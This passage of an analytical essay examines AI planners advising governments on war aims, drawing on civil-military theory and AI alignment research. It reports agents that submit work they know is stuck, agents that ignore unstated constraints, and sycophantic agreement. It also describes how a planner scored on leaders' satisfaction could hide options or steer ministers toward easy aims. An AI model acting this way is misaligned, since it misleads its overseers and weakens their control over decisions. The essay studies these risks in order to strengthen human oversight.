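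A planner ordered to retake the island quickly is in a similar position. It can sacrifice soldiers, missiles and the patience of allies for speed, and its objective doesn't reward it for saving any of them. Before the war with Iran, General Caine pointed out one such omission when he warned about munitions stocks.

The theorem does not prove that a fixed-aim planner would ruin a campaign. The agent in the model acts on the world and keeps optimising indefinitely, whereas a planning tool drafts a plan and stops, and a commander can refuse to sign it. Human agents also work from incomplete instructions. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares designers of AI objectives to people who write contracts, who also struggle to put what they intend into terms that someone else can carry out. An officer ordered only to retake the island would fill in much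 of what the order omits, because he knows that his government wants the islanders alive.

Language models have absorbed much of this common knowledge, and one given the same order would very likely mention casualties. The bare example therefore exaggerates how crude a modern planner would be. But a planner could mention casualties without giving them the weight that ministers would. *Governing AI Agents*, a law paper, observes that incomplete goals cause particular trouble in situations that the designers did not foresee (*Governing AI Agents* (2025)), and wars produce many such situations.

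Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine two remedies. The first is to make the agent leave every unnamed feature unchanged. This works in the mathematics, but it is hard to build without a list of those features, and an army cannot fight over an island without changing much of it.

The other remedy is for the principal to check the results at regular intervals and then keep the objective, replace it or switch the agent off. These checks alone guarantee nothing, because the agent could destroy something precious for a tiny gain before the first check, so the only safe choice would be to switch the agent off at once. The paper therefore also assumes that the agent is efficient, meaning that it gives up an unnamed feature only when this helps a named one.

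With an efficient agent, the principal should name the features whose improvement would currently benefit her most for the resources used. After the agent improves them a little, she reassesses and names a new set if her priorities have shifted. Each small step leaves her better off. In the website example, the designers would initially include diversity or well-being in the objective only if those were scarce, and would stop trying to increase revenue once it had caught up. If the agent also keeps the unnamed features unchanged at each step, and the principal chooses well which ones to name, the process leads to the best possible outcome.

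These guarantees require that the agent not change the world faster than the principal can react, and that it not obstruct her when she revises the objective. A blockade might meet the first requirement, since ministers can review it every week. An assault does not, because most of the 4,000 casualties could come before the first review. A planner that only drafts does better than either, because ministers can read the draft, notice the casualties and change the order before anyone lands, but only if the draft forecasts the things they forgot to mention.

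The principal in this model knows what she wants throughout, and her revisions correct a bad description of what she wants. The paper leaves a principal's uncertainty about her own preferences to future work. The model gives a government good reason to keep amending its orders to an AI planner, by adding a casualty limit or dropping a deadline. It does not support Cohen's strong claim, because nobody in the model comes to want something new.

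### Whether an AI can be Huntington's professional

Huntington argued that officers should have autonomy because they belonged to a profession, with its own expertise, responsibility and corporateness. A government that lets an AI planner decide how to pursue the government's aim is giving it the same autonomy, and should ask whether the planner also has these three qualities.

An AI planner comes closest to Huntington's officer in expertise. The Nellis result suggests that software can already produce workable options faster than experienced people when somebody has prepared the problem for it. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that in 2022 an Army corps using Maven needed 20 people for targeting work that had taken 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. But Huntington's officer has to direct large forces against an enemy who is trying to mislead him. A two-week test on clean data is weak evidence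 that software could do this, because such an enemy would have every reason to corrupt the data.

Responsibility is a much bigger problem. A fixed-aim planner resembles Huntington's research chemist more than his physician, because it will apply the same skill to any aim within its limits. A court martial can try a commander for a reckless assault, and his colleagues can despise him for it, but software has nothing to lose from either. A government can protect itself in future by retraining or withdrawing a bad planner, but that doesn't hold anyone to account for what has already happened.

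AI planners also lack corporateness, because they have no equivalent of the officer corps to set their standards. Scale AI sells both its agents and an "engine" for testing AI, which it calls "AI's judgment layer". Surgeons, by contrast, do not sell the exams that license them, though selling both does not necessarily make Scale AI's tests bad.

The companies also set some limits themselves. In late February 2026 Anthropic refused to give the American government unrestricted access to its Claude models, which can run inside Palantir's software. According to NDTV's *US Military Could Use AI Chatbots For War Planning, Palantir Demo Suggests*, Anthropic objected to two uses in particular, surveillance of Americans on a mass scale and weapons that work with full autonomy. The Pentagon then declared the company's products a "supply-chain risk", and Anthropic sued. A planner's maker may have some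 say over policy even if the planner has none, and Huntington's theory does not account for a supplier with its own views.

His bargain also depends on the soldier staying within his own sphere. Scale AI describes agents as working under "strict, engineered controls", which for now would limit them to urgent but reversible tasks, such as redirecting surveillance or drafting courses of action. People would still approve operational orders. The company concedes in the same paper that no complex system is infallible, and that testing must find the conditions in which one works reliably.

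A fixed-aim planner depends heavily on such controls, because the design keeps policy with the leaders by confining the system to an aim and a set of limits. If the system sometimes exceeds its authority, leaders can rely on a casualty limit or a ban on striking the mainland only to the extent that someone else checks the plan for violations. A planner that can only write drafts can do less damage by exceeding its authority than one that can also search military networks or send orders.

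Huntington's officer is loyal to the office, not to the person who holds it. A planner that checks only a password obeys whoever enters it, whether or not that person still holds office. If parliament dismissed the defence minister, the planner would still draft plans for him until somebody cancelled his access. Engineers can tie access to the office and require a second official to confirm important orders, which would handle most ordinary cases. These safeguards would not settle whom the system should obey when the authority itself is in dispute, as Ben-Gurion's was in July 1948.

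A leader could also misuse the planner without exceeding his authority. Suppose he set the 30-day deadline because of an election on day 35. The planner would search for the fastest assault exactly as it would if the deadline were due to the weather. If the leader's office then adjusted the system to favour plans that helped his party, the planner would become a tool of subjective control, and the officers who received its plans might see only the ranking and not the adjustment.

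Huntington could leave an immoral order to the officer's own conscience, and a large staff contains many people who may object, delay or resign. A planner that takes its aim as given has no such conscience. Replacing most of a staff with software also leaves fewer people who might refuse.

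## An AI planner that helps leaders work out their aims

A minister who orders his staff to retake an island within 30 days may not yet know whether he wants to govern it again or only to force the enemy off it. A dialogue planner treats his order as a provisional aim and uses draft plans and questions to help him decide. This design is still a proposal, modelled on Cohen's unequal dialogue.

The planner first records the order word for word, with who gave it and when. It then drafts plans for each thing the order could reasonably mean. It drafts the assault and the blockade in case the government wants to hold the island, and also a plan to press for a mutual withdrawal in case the government only wants the enemy to leave.

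Next, the planner sets out what each plan gives up. The assault would probably meet the deadline, with about 4,000 casualties. The withdrawal would cause about 50, but it would keep the government's own troops off the island as well as the enemy's. The planner can then ask the minister whether he would accept an island without a garrison to avoid most of those casualties. He and his officers also question the planner, perhaps about the tides it assumed for the assault, or why the neighbour would agree to withdraw. The planner revises its drafts, and the cycle repeats until the minister decides or events force him to. He may well keep his original aim. Whatever he chooses, the planner records his decision and his reasons, then plans for that aim.

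The dialogue is unequal in Cohen's sense because only the minister can change the aim. But the planner asks many of the questions, whereas Cohen's statesmen asked most of them themselves. Foch's question to Clemenceau about annexing the Rhineland is a fair precedent for the planner's questions.

The record would also help to show whether a government changed its aims because it learned something or let them drift. If it has written down what it wanted in March, what it wanted in June and why it changed its mind, it cannot easily claim that its aim never changed. For the same reason, a leader who is bargaining with the enemy may not want such a record.

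### Drafts that hide a choice

A staff can now get a polished plan from a language model in seconds and may not notice that nobody has chosen between the aims the plan serves. Denzel (2026) describes this danger from experience in *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not*. He is a Marine Corps planner at the headquarters of US Forces Japan, where he and his colleagues used language models, including a version of Anthropic's Claude inside Maven, to help write a campaign plan.

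The headquarters has to keep forces ready, manage the alliance with Japan, carry out policy and conduct diplomacy, often at the same time. The models kept producing neat accounts of the command's purpose, usually by ranking one of its roles above another. Denzel warns that balanced, complete-looking plans let a staff avoid deciding what matters most. He has seen staffs proceed as if a coherent AI recommendation could replace a decision.

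Denzel's remedy relies on the same speed. Because a new draft took almost no effort, the planners could generate several accounts of the command's purpose and look for where each one failed. They finally advised the commander to accept three roles with separate missions rather than force his command into any single account. Denzel thinks staffs should always show commanders several framings and analyze where each one fails.

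This is one officer's account of his own headquarters, with no comparison group. It is also slightly at odds with his argument that campaigns succeed by putting one purpose ahead of the rest, since his command declined to rank its roles. It is still useful evidence for a dialogue planner, because comparing AI drafts seems to have changed what a military organisation thought it was for. However, the planners noticed the pattern themselves rather than having the software point it out, and the case concerns the role of a peacetime headquarters rather than a war aim.

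Space Command's planning event in November 2025 used a similar method on a larger scale. According to U.S. Space Command's *USSPACECOM hosts first AI-enabled summit* (2025), more than 70 leaders met for four days and formed four teams, each with its own "lens". One team imagined Space Command supporting other commands, and another imagined the reverse. The other two looked at work with allies and at joint work with cyber and special operations forces. The teams used three AI tools, and each team switched tools on the second day to compare the results.

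The lens in which other commands supported Space Command produced the most options, but a large number of options does not show that the method worked, since AI tools can produce options almost without limit. All the teams also worked from the same five objectives, so the lenses varied the means but not the aims. A dialogue planner would give each team a different reading of the objectives.

### The assistance game

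AI researchers have a mathematical model of a machine that does not know what its user wants. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) sets out the version that most later work uses, now usually called an assistance game. A human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, which depends on a goal that only the human knows.

The robot starts with a probability for each goal the human might have. It watches what the human does or says, updates the probabilities, and chooses the action with the highest expected value for the human. The robot gains only when the human gains, so it has a reason to learn the human's goal, and the human has a reason to teach it.

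In one of their examples, a human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, while a robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the human values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48. Working alone, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. But the robot might take this as a strong preference and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each, her own items are worth 1, but the robot can infer that she is nearly indifferent and make 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.04 on her own items and gains 3.2 from the robot's. Likewise, a minister who only slightly prefers to hold the island should tell the planner that it is a close call.

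For years researchers could solve these games only in very simple settings, typically with about ten or fewer possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help people build houses in Minecraft without seeing the plan, which could be for any of more than 10^400 houses. In tests with a simulated builder, the assistant cut the number of blocks the builder had to place or break from about 200 to 158, while the share of the house completed rose from 71 to 80 percent. It also reduced the work of human players, who rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human assistant.

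Digging foundations required little knowledge of the planned house, so the assistant could start on them early. When it built a wall too high and a player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest. A military planner could similarly start finding ships and fuel while the minister is still deciding on an aim, as long as every aim being considered needs them.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) adapts the game to assistants that use ordinary language. The system writes down several guesses about what the user wants and weighs them against the conversation so far. It simulates how the user might answer a question and estimates how much better it could act afterwards. It subtracts a penalty for asking, and asks only if the result is still better than acting at once.

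In tests on household tasks with simulated users, the system satisfied 56 to 59 percent of the users' preferences, compared with 44 percent for a model specially trained to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. In a separate test on ambiguous questions, where users could easily correct a wrong answer, the system often estimated that asking first would gain nothing. Acting without asking first is better suited to military choices that can be reversed, such as a blockade that a minister can call off in its first week, than to irreversible ones such as an assault.

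### What an answer is worth

Suppose the planner assigns a probability of 0.6 that the minister wants to hold the island and 0.4 that he only wants enemy forces gone. The values below already account for casualties and the chance of failure.

| Plan | Value if he wants to hold the island | Value if he only wants enemy forces gone | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Assault | 60 | 20 | 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 20 = 44 |
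| B. Blockade | 50 | 55 | 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 55 = 52 |
| C. Pressure for mutual withdrawal | 10 | 80 | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 80 = 38 |

If the planner cannot ask, it should recommend B, because the blockade does fairly well whichever aim the minister has.

If the planner can ask and the answer is fully reliable, it will recommend A to a minister who wants to hold the island and C to one who only wants the enemy gone. The expected value is then 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 80 = 68. The answer raises the expected value by 16, so the planner should ask unless the delay or distraction would do more harm than that.

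But a minister who has not seen the plans may misjudge what he wants. He may say he wants to hold the island because it sounds resolute, and regret it when he sees the casualty estimate. If his answer is right 80 percent of the time, whichever aim he has, the planner still does best to follow it.

| What he wants | What he says | Probability | Plan and its value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
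| To hold the island | To hold it | 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 | A, 60 | 28.8 |
| To hold the island | Enemy gone | 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 | C, 10 | 1.2 |
| Enemy gone | Enemy gone | 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 | C, 80 | 25.6 |
| Enemy gone | To hold it | 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 | A, 20 | 1.6 |

The contributions add up to 57.2. The question is now worth 5.2, about a third of its value when the answer was fully reliable. If the minister is right only 70 percent of the time, the question is worth nothing, because the planner can do no better than recommend B whatever he says.

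The best argument for showing a leader draft plans before asking him what he wants is that the drafts may make his answer more reliable. If reading them raised its reliability from 80 to 95 percent, the expected value would rise from 57.2 to 65.3. These percentages are invented, and nobody has measured how much reading draft plans improves leaders' answers.

Asking also takes time. In *Synthesized Command & Control*, a Breaking Defense opinion piece, Elise Annett and James Giordano of the National Defense University argue that stopping an automated system for human approval slows it down and narrows the human's options. They would build the commander's intent into the software beforehand, as limits and weights that guide every automated decision. This makes sense for a missile defence that has seconds to act, but a cabinet deciding what it wants from a war usually has days or weeks. Engineers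 also can't encode the intent until somebody knows what it is.

### Whether AI agents ask

The calculation assumes that the planner asks whenever the answer is worth more than the interruption. Tests of AI agents in 2025 and 2026 suggest that the planner would often fail to ask. Because the tests used software, office and household tasks with simulated users, they provide some evidence about the agents' habits but little about war.

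*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) comes from Scale AI, the company behind Thunderforge. It tested AI agents on 300 database and software tasks, each with three to five necessary pieces of information removed or made unclear. An agent could ask a simulated colleague for help, but the colleague gave useful answers only to questions about that information. The table shows how many tasks each model completed in at least one of three attempts.

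| Model | Database tasks, full information | Database tasks, agent must ask | Software tasks, full information | Software tasks, agent must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |

This is a severe test, because an agent that finds three of four gaps still fails. The developers have since released newer models. But the agents' mistakes are instructive. The GPT models rarely noticed that anything was missing. Claude often did, but in 45 percent of one group of its failures it recognised that it was stuck and submitted its work anyway.

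Trinh and colleagues also found that most gaps become visible only after work has begun. Claude asked about 61 percent of the gaps when it had full access to the database and 11 percent when it had only the written task. This is another reason for a dialogue planner to start drafting before deciding what to ask.

Whether an AI agent asks for clarification also depends on what is wrong with its instructions. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote seven versions of each of 48 computer tasks. One version was complete, and in each of the others the goal, the context or the constraints were either ambiguous or missing. They ran five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, with four harnesses, the software that feeds a model information and runs its tools. Over 20,160 runs, agents asked for clarification 31.8 percent of the time when the goal was missing, but only 13.2 percent when it was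 ambiguous. "Retake the island" is an ambiguous goal, the kind agents seldom asked about.

Agents asked least often about constraints, in about 5 percent of runs. When the instructions left out a constraint, they completed 77.5 percent of the tasks, and every completed task broke the missing rule, which nobody had told them. A minister who forgets to mention the islanders' safety would put his planner in the same position, and the planner would probably give him a finished plan without asking.

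Builders can change these habits. In Huang and colleagues' tests, agents using one harness asked questions in 26.6 percent of runs with incomplete instructions, while agents using the other three averaged between 8.5 and 10.7 percent. Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model by rewarding questions about real gaps and penalising irrelevant ones. It asked better questions and completed more tasks, even in a kind of work it had not trained on. But Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that ordinary reasoning agents asked fewer questions when they reasoned for longer.

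Models differ widely in whether and when they ask questions. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave each of three models 100 sessions of office work with incomplete instructions. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52 percent of its sessions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 percent, while Gemini 3 Flash never asked. When GPT-5.2 and Claude asked, they were on average nearly halfway through the job. A late question does little harm if the planner only writes drafts, but it could be useless if the planner has already sent orders.

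*Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) comes closest to comparing a fixed-aim planner with a dialogue planner. It tested agents on 64 software and research tasks in which the simulated user did not know everything the work required. Some agents were told to treat the user's instruction as complete, and others to treat it as evidence of what the task needed, inspect the project and ask questions where necessary. The second group scored 16 to 34 points higher on meeting the tasks' requirements.

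The success rates of eight leading models still fell by 53 to 67 percentage points when they received the partial instruction instead of a complete one, and four rounds of submission and feedback did not close the gap. Many agents fixed the specific problem the user reported without finding the rule behind it. The experiment supports treating instructions as provisional, but its requirements were fixed beforehand, and the agents could have found all of them in the project's files. If a government has not decided on a war aim, a planner cannot find one in existing documents.

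Agents can also forget what they have been told. In *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), simulated developers revealed their requirements gradually, and the strongest models completed roughly half as many tasks as they did with full instructions. Some forgot earlier requirements as feedback accumulated. A dialogue planner therefore needs to keep a written record of the leader's decisions and check every draft against it.

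How well asking works also depends on who answers. *Beyond Oracle Communication* (2026) tested an agent that simply asked questions. It succeeded in about 77 percent of tasks with simulated users who depended on it, but in only 41 percent with those who avoided its questions. Feaver and Kohn observed that presidents put off decisions to keep their options open, so a planner should probably expect an evasive user.

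### Aims that do not exist yet

The assistance game assumes that the human already has a goal. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' version, the goal is drawn at random before play begins, the human sees it immediately, and it never changes. Some newer work, including *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), keeps this assumption. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets the human's preferences change from round to round, but fixes the whole sequence before the game starts, so nothing the assistant shows the human can alter it.

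If the minister will form his aim only while arguing over plans, as Cohen's strong claim implies, he does not yet want either outcome. There is then no fact about his aim for the planner to assign a probability of 0.6, or for his answer to get right 80 percent of the time, and the figures of 68 and 57.2 lose their meaning. Denzel makes a similar point about commanders, arguing that analysis cannot discover a priority in the data because someone in authority has to assert it.

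The assistance game therefore fits Cohen's weak claim better. It shows how questions help a planner serve an aim that its leader holds but has stated badly. But it usually assumes a single leader. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that serves several people with different goals, as a planner for a cabinet would. Fickinger and colleagues warn that people may misrepresent their preferences to influence the result. A minister who mildly prefers to hold the island could claim that he would resign if the cabinet gave it up.

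Many people have partly formed aims, which they cannot state but recognise when they see them. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoverLLM*, give the example of a user who asks for a personal essay with a "unique" tone. Asking her which tone she means does not help, because she does not know. After reading one draft that is too emotional and another that is too distant, she realises that she wants something revealing but restrained. *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (2026) likewise reports that its simulated users behaved in a plausibly human way only when they discovered what they wanted step by step.

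Kim and colleagues built a simulated user whose wishes become more specific as the assistant shows her relevant options, and trained small language models by rewarding them for helping her find those wishes. The trained models uncovered about 10 percent more of the wishes than the best alternatives, in shorter conversations. Participants in a 75-person study were more satisfied and finished their writing sooner. Telling an untrained model to help users discover their wishes worked when the model offered concrete options, but backfired when it mostly asked questions the users could not answer.

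These results favour a planner that shows a minister draft settlements over one that only interviews him, but they come from writing and drawing tasks, where a bad draft harms nobody. Kim and colleagues also say that they model people discovering a wish they were already disposed towards, not constructing a new one. They assume that users never abandon a wish once they have found it, whereas Truman's government gave up fighting for a united Korea within a year.

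If leaders construct their aims in conversation, the planner helps to shape those aims, even without flattery or deliberate persuasion. Its designers must then decide which version of the leader's wishes it should serve. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) illustrates this problem with a cooking game in which a human comes to enjoy whichever job he does, carrying plates or delivering onions. He starts out caring only about plates. A robot that serves his original preference has an incentive to stop him from ever trying onions, even if trying them would leave him better off.

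A planner that scored every draft against the minister's first order would have the same incentive to hide the mutual withdrawal from him, in case he came to prefer it. If it instead scored drafts against whatever he ended up wanting, it could raise its score by steering him towards an aim that is easy to achieve.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes that people set limits on how far a system may shift their preferences and beliefs. A minister could require the planner to include the best plan for his original aim in every round, and to give each alternative the same space and the same kind of evidence. His officers could check whether the planner had followed these rules, but they would find it much harder to tell whether he had changed his mind because of the casualty estimate or because of how the planner presented it.

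## Whether leaders can keep the upper hand over an AI planner

A minister can keep the legal power to overrule his advisers but gradually stop using it. In *The New Unequal Dialogue*, Echevarria (2020) expected AI to change Cohen's model in this way. He called the essay speculative and wrote it before chatbots were widely used. He was thinking of software that makes a general's forecasts more reliable by searching historical cases, war games and other data for patterns.

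Echevarria argued that civilians can dispute military advice because it is a matter of opinion. Wolfowitz could dismiss General Shinseki's troop estimate for Iraq because it rested on one man's experience. Dismissing the same number from software with a good record would have been riskier. The software would only have to be consistently better than human judgment. Americans already think more highly of soldiers than of politicians, so a president would have little to gain by contradicting such advice. The president would still have the legal authority to make the final decision, but Echevarria expected him to defer in practice, making the dialogue equal or tilting it towards the military. Echevarria also suggested debating whether military considerations should have some veto over policy.

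His argument works better for means than for aims. If software has forecast troop numbers accurately, that is a reason to trust its next forecast, but not to trust it on whether a stable Iraq is worth that many troops.

Echevarria also assumed that a general would present the analysis. If the AI advises the minister directly, influence may pass to whoever trains it rather than to the military. The minister can question the planner for as long as he likes without offending it, and can replace it without the political trouble that dismissing McClellan or MacArthur caused. But he cannot make it fear punishment, and in Feaver's theory that fear keeps officers working. The statesmen Cohen studied learned about their generals by watching them defend a plan, but a language model may defend a bad plan as fluently as a good one.

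Governments have so far concentrated on ensuring that humans make the final decision. According to Erskine and Miller's *Computer says, “war”* (2026), Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Such promises do not cover the advice people receive before they decide, and negotiators have rarely discussed limits on AI that advises a government whether to go to war.

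### Deference

*AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a war game at the US Army War College on 18 July 2025 in which a team used Donovan, a Scale AI system that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network. Because of earlier experiments, the organisers at first discouraged the team from using AI. As soon as they allowed it, the team asked Donovan for a plan. The plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources, and the players took half an hour to notice. Even then one of them said, "The machine said it was okay." The delay nearly lost them the game.

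Donovan's performance did not justify this trust. *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter* (Wilcox and Pfaff, 2025) reports that during a week-long game in May 2025, Donovan could not calculate reliably or reason about geography. Its answers about how long a unit would take to move were guesses. The programme that paid for the licences could not pay the vendor to fix these faults.

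In a game on 1 July, by contrast, student strategists had to propose an American response to a Chinese cyber-attack, and their final proposal was far less aggressive than Donovan's first recommendation. This is evidence that people can reject an AI's advice. The game is weaker evidence for Wilcox and Metcalf's claim that AI cannot make the leap of inference that an unprecedented situation demands. They cite Donovan's failure to bring up Taiwan, but the students didn't bring it up either, and nothing in the scenario mentioned it.

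Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal, and the evidence of deference consists of one team and one remark. GPT-4o was also an old model by 2026. Better models make fewer mistakes, though people may check them less as a result. Erskine and Miller add that users who mistake fluent software for a reasoning adviser are more likely to defer to it.

Deferring to a good adviser can be sensible, however. Suppose a planner's forecasts are right 90 percent of the time. By questioning them, a minister corrects half of the wrong ones but also talks himself out of a tenth of the right ones. He is then right 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 86 percent of the time, less often than if he had accepted every forecast. If the planner is right only 60 percent of the time, the same questioning raises his accuracy to 74 percent. A minister therefore needs to know how accurate his planner is to judge how much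 to question it. This reasoning applies only to forecasts, because nobody can score a war aim as right or wrong in the same way.

### Flattery

A planner can also agree too readily with the minister, which researchers call sycophancy. *Digital Yes-Men* (Kwik, 2025), a paper on military AI, defines sycophancy as AI's tendency to align its output with the user's views even when those views are incorrect.

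*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) cites a study in which models abandoned their first answer for the user's in 58.2 percent of cases. According to *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), the questions were medical and mathematical, and the models went from a correct answer to an incorrect one in 14.7 percent of cases. So only about a quarter of the changes turned a right answer into a wrong one. *BASIL* (2025) points out that a user who objects may be supplying real evidence, so a model that changes its answer may be acting rationally.

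An AI planner would have to distinguish a minister's statements about what he would accept from his factual claims. If he says he would accept a demilitarised island, the planner should believe him, because he is the authority on that, but it should check his claim that the tide will be high at dawn. A system that learns to defer to him about what he would accept could easily defer to him about facts too.

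Other tests measure how often models take the user's side. *PARROT* (2025) summarises one, ELEPHANT, which put 10,404 queries to 11 models and found that they affirmed users far more than people did when giving advice. ELEPHANT also measures whether a model fails to challenge the user's description of a situation when it should. That failure would do the most damage in a dialogue planner, because the planner is supposed to find out whether a minister who asks how to retake the island is right to see his problem as one of taking ground.

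Training probably encourages such agreement. Developers commonly train models on people's choices between two answers. *PARROT* reports an estimate, based on about 15,000 such comparisons, that an answer is about 6 percent more likely to win if it matches the user's beliefs. *A Rational Analysis* cites experiments in which agreeable models left people more certain and more extreme in their views, yet people trusted those models more and thought them less biased. A leader is therefore a poor judge of whether his planner flatters him. Cohen saw a similar problem with Johnson and Westmoreland, who he thought got on too well, and General Caine reportedly softened his objections in front of Trump.

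These measurements have limits. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, object that researchers call answers sycophantic without testing how people perceive them. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) improves on simple counts of agreement by first grading whether the user's claim deserved correction. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) separates praise for the user, which a minister can ignore, from agreement with a false claim, which then ends up in the plan.

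A staff can test an AI planner for flattery more easily than it can test a general. It can put the same question to the planner several times, with the minister's opinion included, removed and reversed, and see whether the casualty estimate changes.

### Persuasion

AI can also change people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several leading models with human persuaders in four experiments. In the first, people rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Competitive debaters, including four world champions, moved opinion 8.3 points further than a neutral chat did. The AI moved it 4.6 points further than the debaters. It also outdid the winners of a persuasion tournament by 5.6 points and, in a later experiment, professional canvassers by 5.9.

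The AI won mainly by saying more. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly human speed and length, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and its advantage over the best debaters vanished. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and people largely couldn't tell them apart.

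This matters to a minister because a planning tool also produces many claims quickly. But the experiments involved survey volunteers talking to strangers, and the AI had instructions to persuade them. A minister has other advisers and usually knows more about the subject. The AI's advantage was somewhat smaller among people who already knew the issue well, at 5.4 points against 7.0 for those who knew less.

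Most of the AI's effect also wore off, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered again five to ten months later. This would reassure a government that is forming a policy slowly, but it does not help one that orders a landing on the afternoon of the briefing. If a minister consults his AI planner every day, the effect may never have time to fade.

### Speed

An AI planner may revise its plans faster than leaders can question them. Small Wars Journal's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (2026) summarises an argument by Elise Annett and James Giordano that AI shortens the time between sensing and response and selects the data and options that commanders see. Wilcox and Metcalf open with an invented scene in which software gives an officer 60 seconds to approve a strike and tells her that each minute of delay raises the risk by 42 percent. The scene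 is not evidence, but it suggests asking who set the time limit in any such system.

Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, doubted that AI would simply speed up war. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* jokes that war at machine speed "is just 10 years away, and it always will be". Software has since drafted courses of action in under a minute at Nellis, so the joke no longer holds for drafting. But Goldfarb and Lindsay's reason for doubt still holds. Faster predictions give an organisation more to coordinate and decide, so it may take just as long to reach a decision.

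The danger is that an AI planner can draft plans faster than ministers can decide on them. If it revises its plan every hour and ministers need a day to question it, they will approve a version that is 24 revisions out of date. The government could freeze the version under discussion and have the staff list every later change. Any change to the aim, a limit or the expected casualties would go back to the ministers. This would be too slow against incoming missiles, so governments have to give those orders in advance, but few decisions about war aims are so urgent.

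Faster planning can also help leaders. If a staff can draft a plan in one day instead of five, ministers have four more days to ask questions, provided that nobody uses that time to attack earlier.

### How a planner could steer leaders towards easy aims

If builders score a planner on how satisfied leaders end up, it could steer the leaders towards an easier aim, even though nobody told it to persuade them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* illustrates this with a man called Bob. A system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. He would rate the first theory at −100, but seeing it turns him into a believer, and he rates each later one at 100. If the system's score is the sum of Bob's ratings at each moment, its total is −100 after the first theory, 0 after the second and 100 after the third. The system therefore converts him, although he would have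 objected at the start.

The paper is about chatbots and recommendation systems, but the same incentive could apply to a war aim. Suppose a minister wants the whole island back and would rate his satisfaction at 100 if he got it. The planner puts the chance of that at 50 percent, so its expected score is 50. Destroying the enemy's main port has a 95 percent chance of success. The minister would have rated that outcome at only 10, but if the briefings gradually persuade him that the port was the real prize, he will rate it at 80, which raises the expected score to 76. The planner therefore scores higher by changing his mind, and he ends the war pleased, even though the port plan's expected score by his original standard was only 9.5.

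People redefine success in this way without AI, and General Breedlove complained that they did so in the war with Iran. An AI planner scored on the wrong measure could do it systematically, without anyone in the headquarters noticing a motive.

The usual way of training language models comes close to creating this incentive, because people judge an answer after they have read it. According to the paper, a model may learn to win approval through flattery, an authoritative manner or omission unless developers take precautions. Rewarding the system only for near-term results removes some of the incentive, since certain kinds of influence take many steps. But other kinds take only one, such as clickbait, which gets a click immediately even though it loses the reader's trust later.

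The paper compares eight ways of scoring an AI system whose users may change what they want, and finds that each either rewards influence people would not want or forbids nearly everything. The most cautious allows influence only if every version of the person would prefer the result to having no AI at all. The minister who first wanted the island and later wanted the port would have to approve the plan both before and after that change, and often the only plan that passes is to do nothing.

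Builders can avoid the worst of this by scoring a planner's forecasts against what happened in exercises, such as how long a crossing took or how much fuel it used, instead of scoring the planner on satisfaction. A planner trained this way would gain nothing by pleasing the minister with a low estimate. But exercises cannot show which aims it should present to him, and it could still steer him by leaving one out.

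### Prediction for machines, judgment for people

Goldfarb and Lindsay would keep AI out of the choice of aims altogether. They divide a decision into prediction, which fills in missing information from data, and judgment, which determines what each outcome is worth. In an example from *War Is from Mars*, a weather forecast gives the chance of rain, but the decision to take an umbrella also depends on how much someone minds getting wet. As machines make prediction easier, people's judgment becomes more valuable because decisions need both.

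They would automate tasks with plentiful data and clear goals, such as logistics. People and machines would work together on intelligence and planning, where data may be plentiful but the judgments are difficult. They would leave strategy and command to people, because the data are poor and the judgments hard. They think AI is of little help in setting a war's objectives and limits, which they consider the highest act of judgment. *War Is from Mars* adds that war goals are "ambiguous, contested, and evolving", and that commanders expect subordinates to justify their advice in an unequal dialogue, something automated systems are poor at doing.

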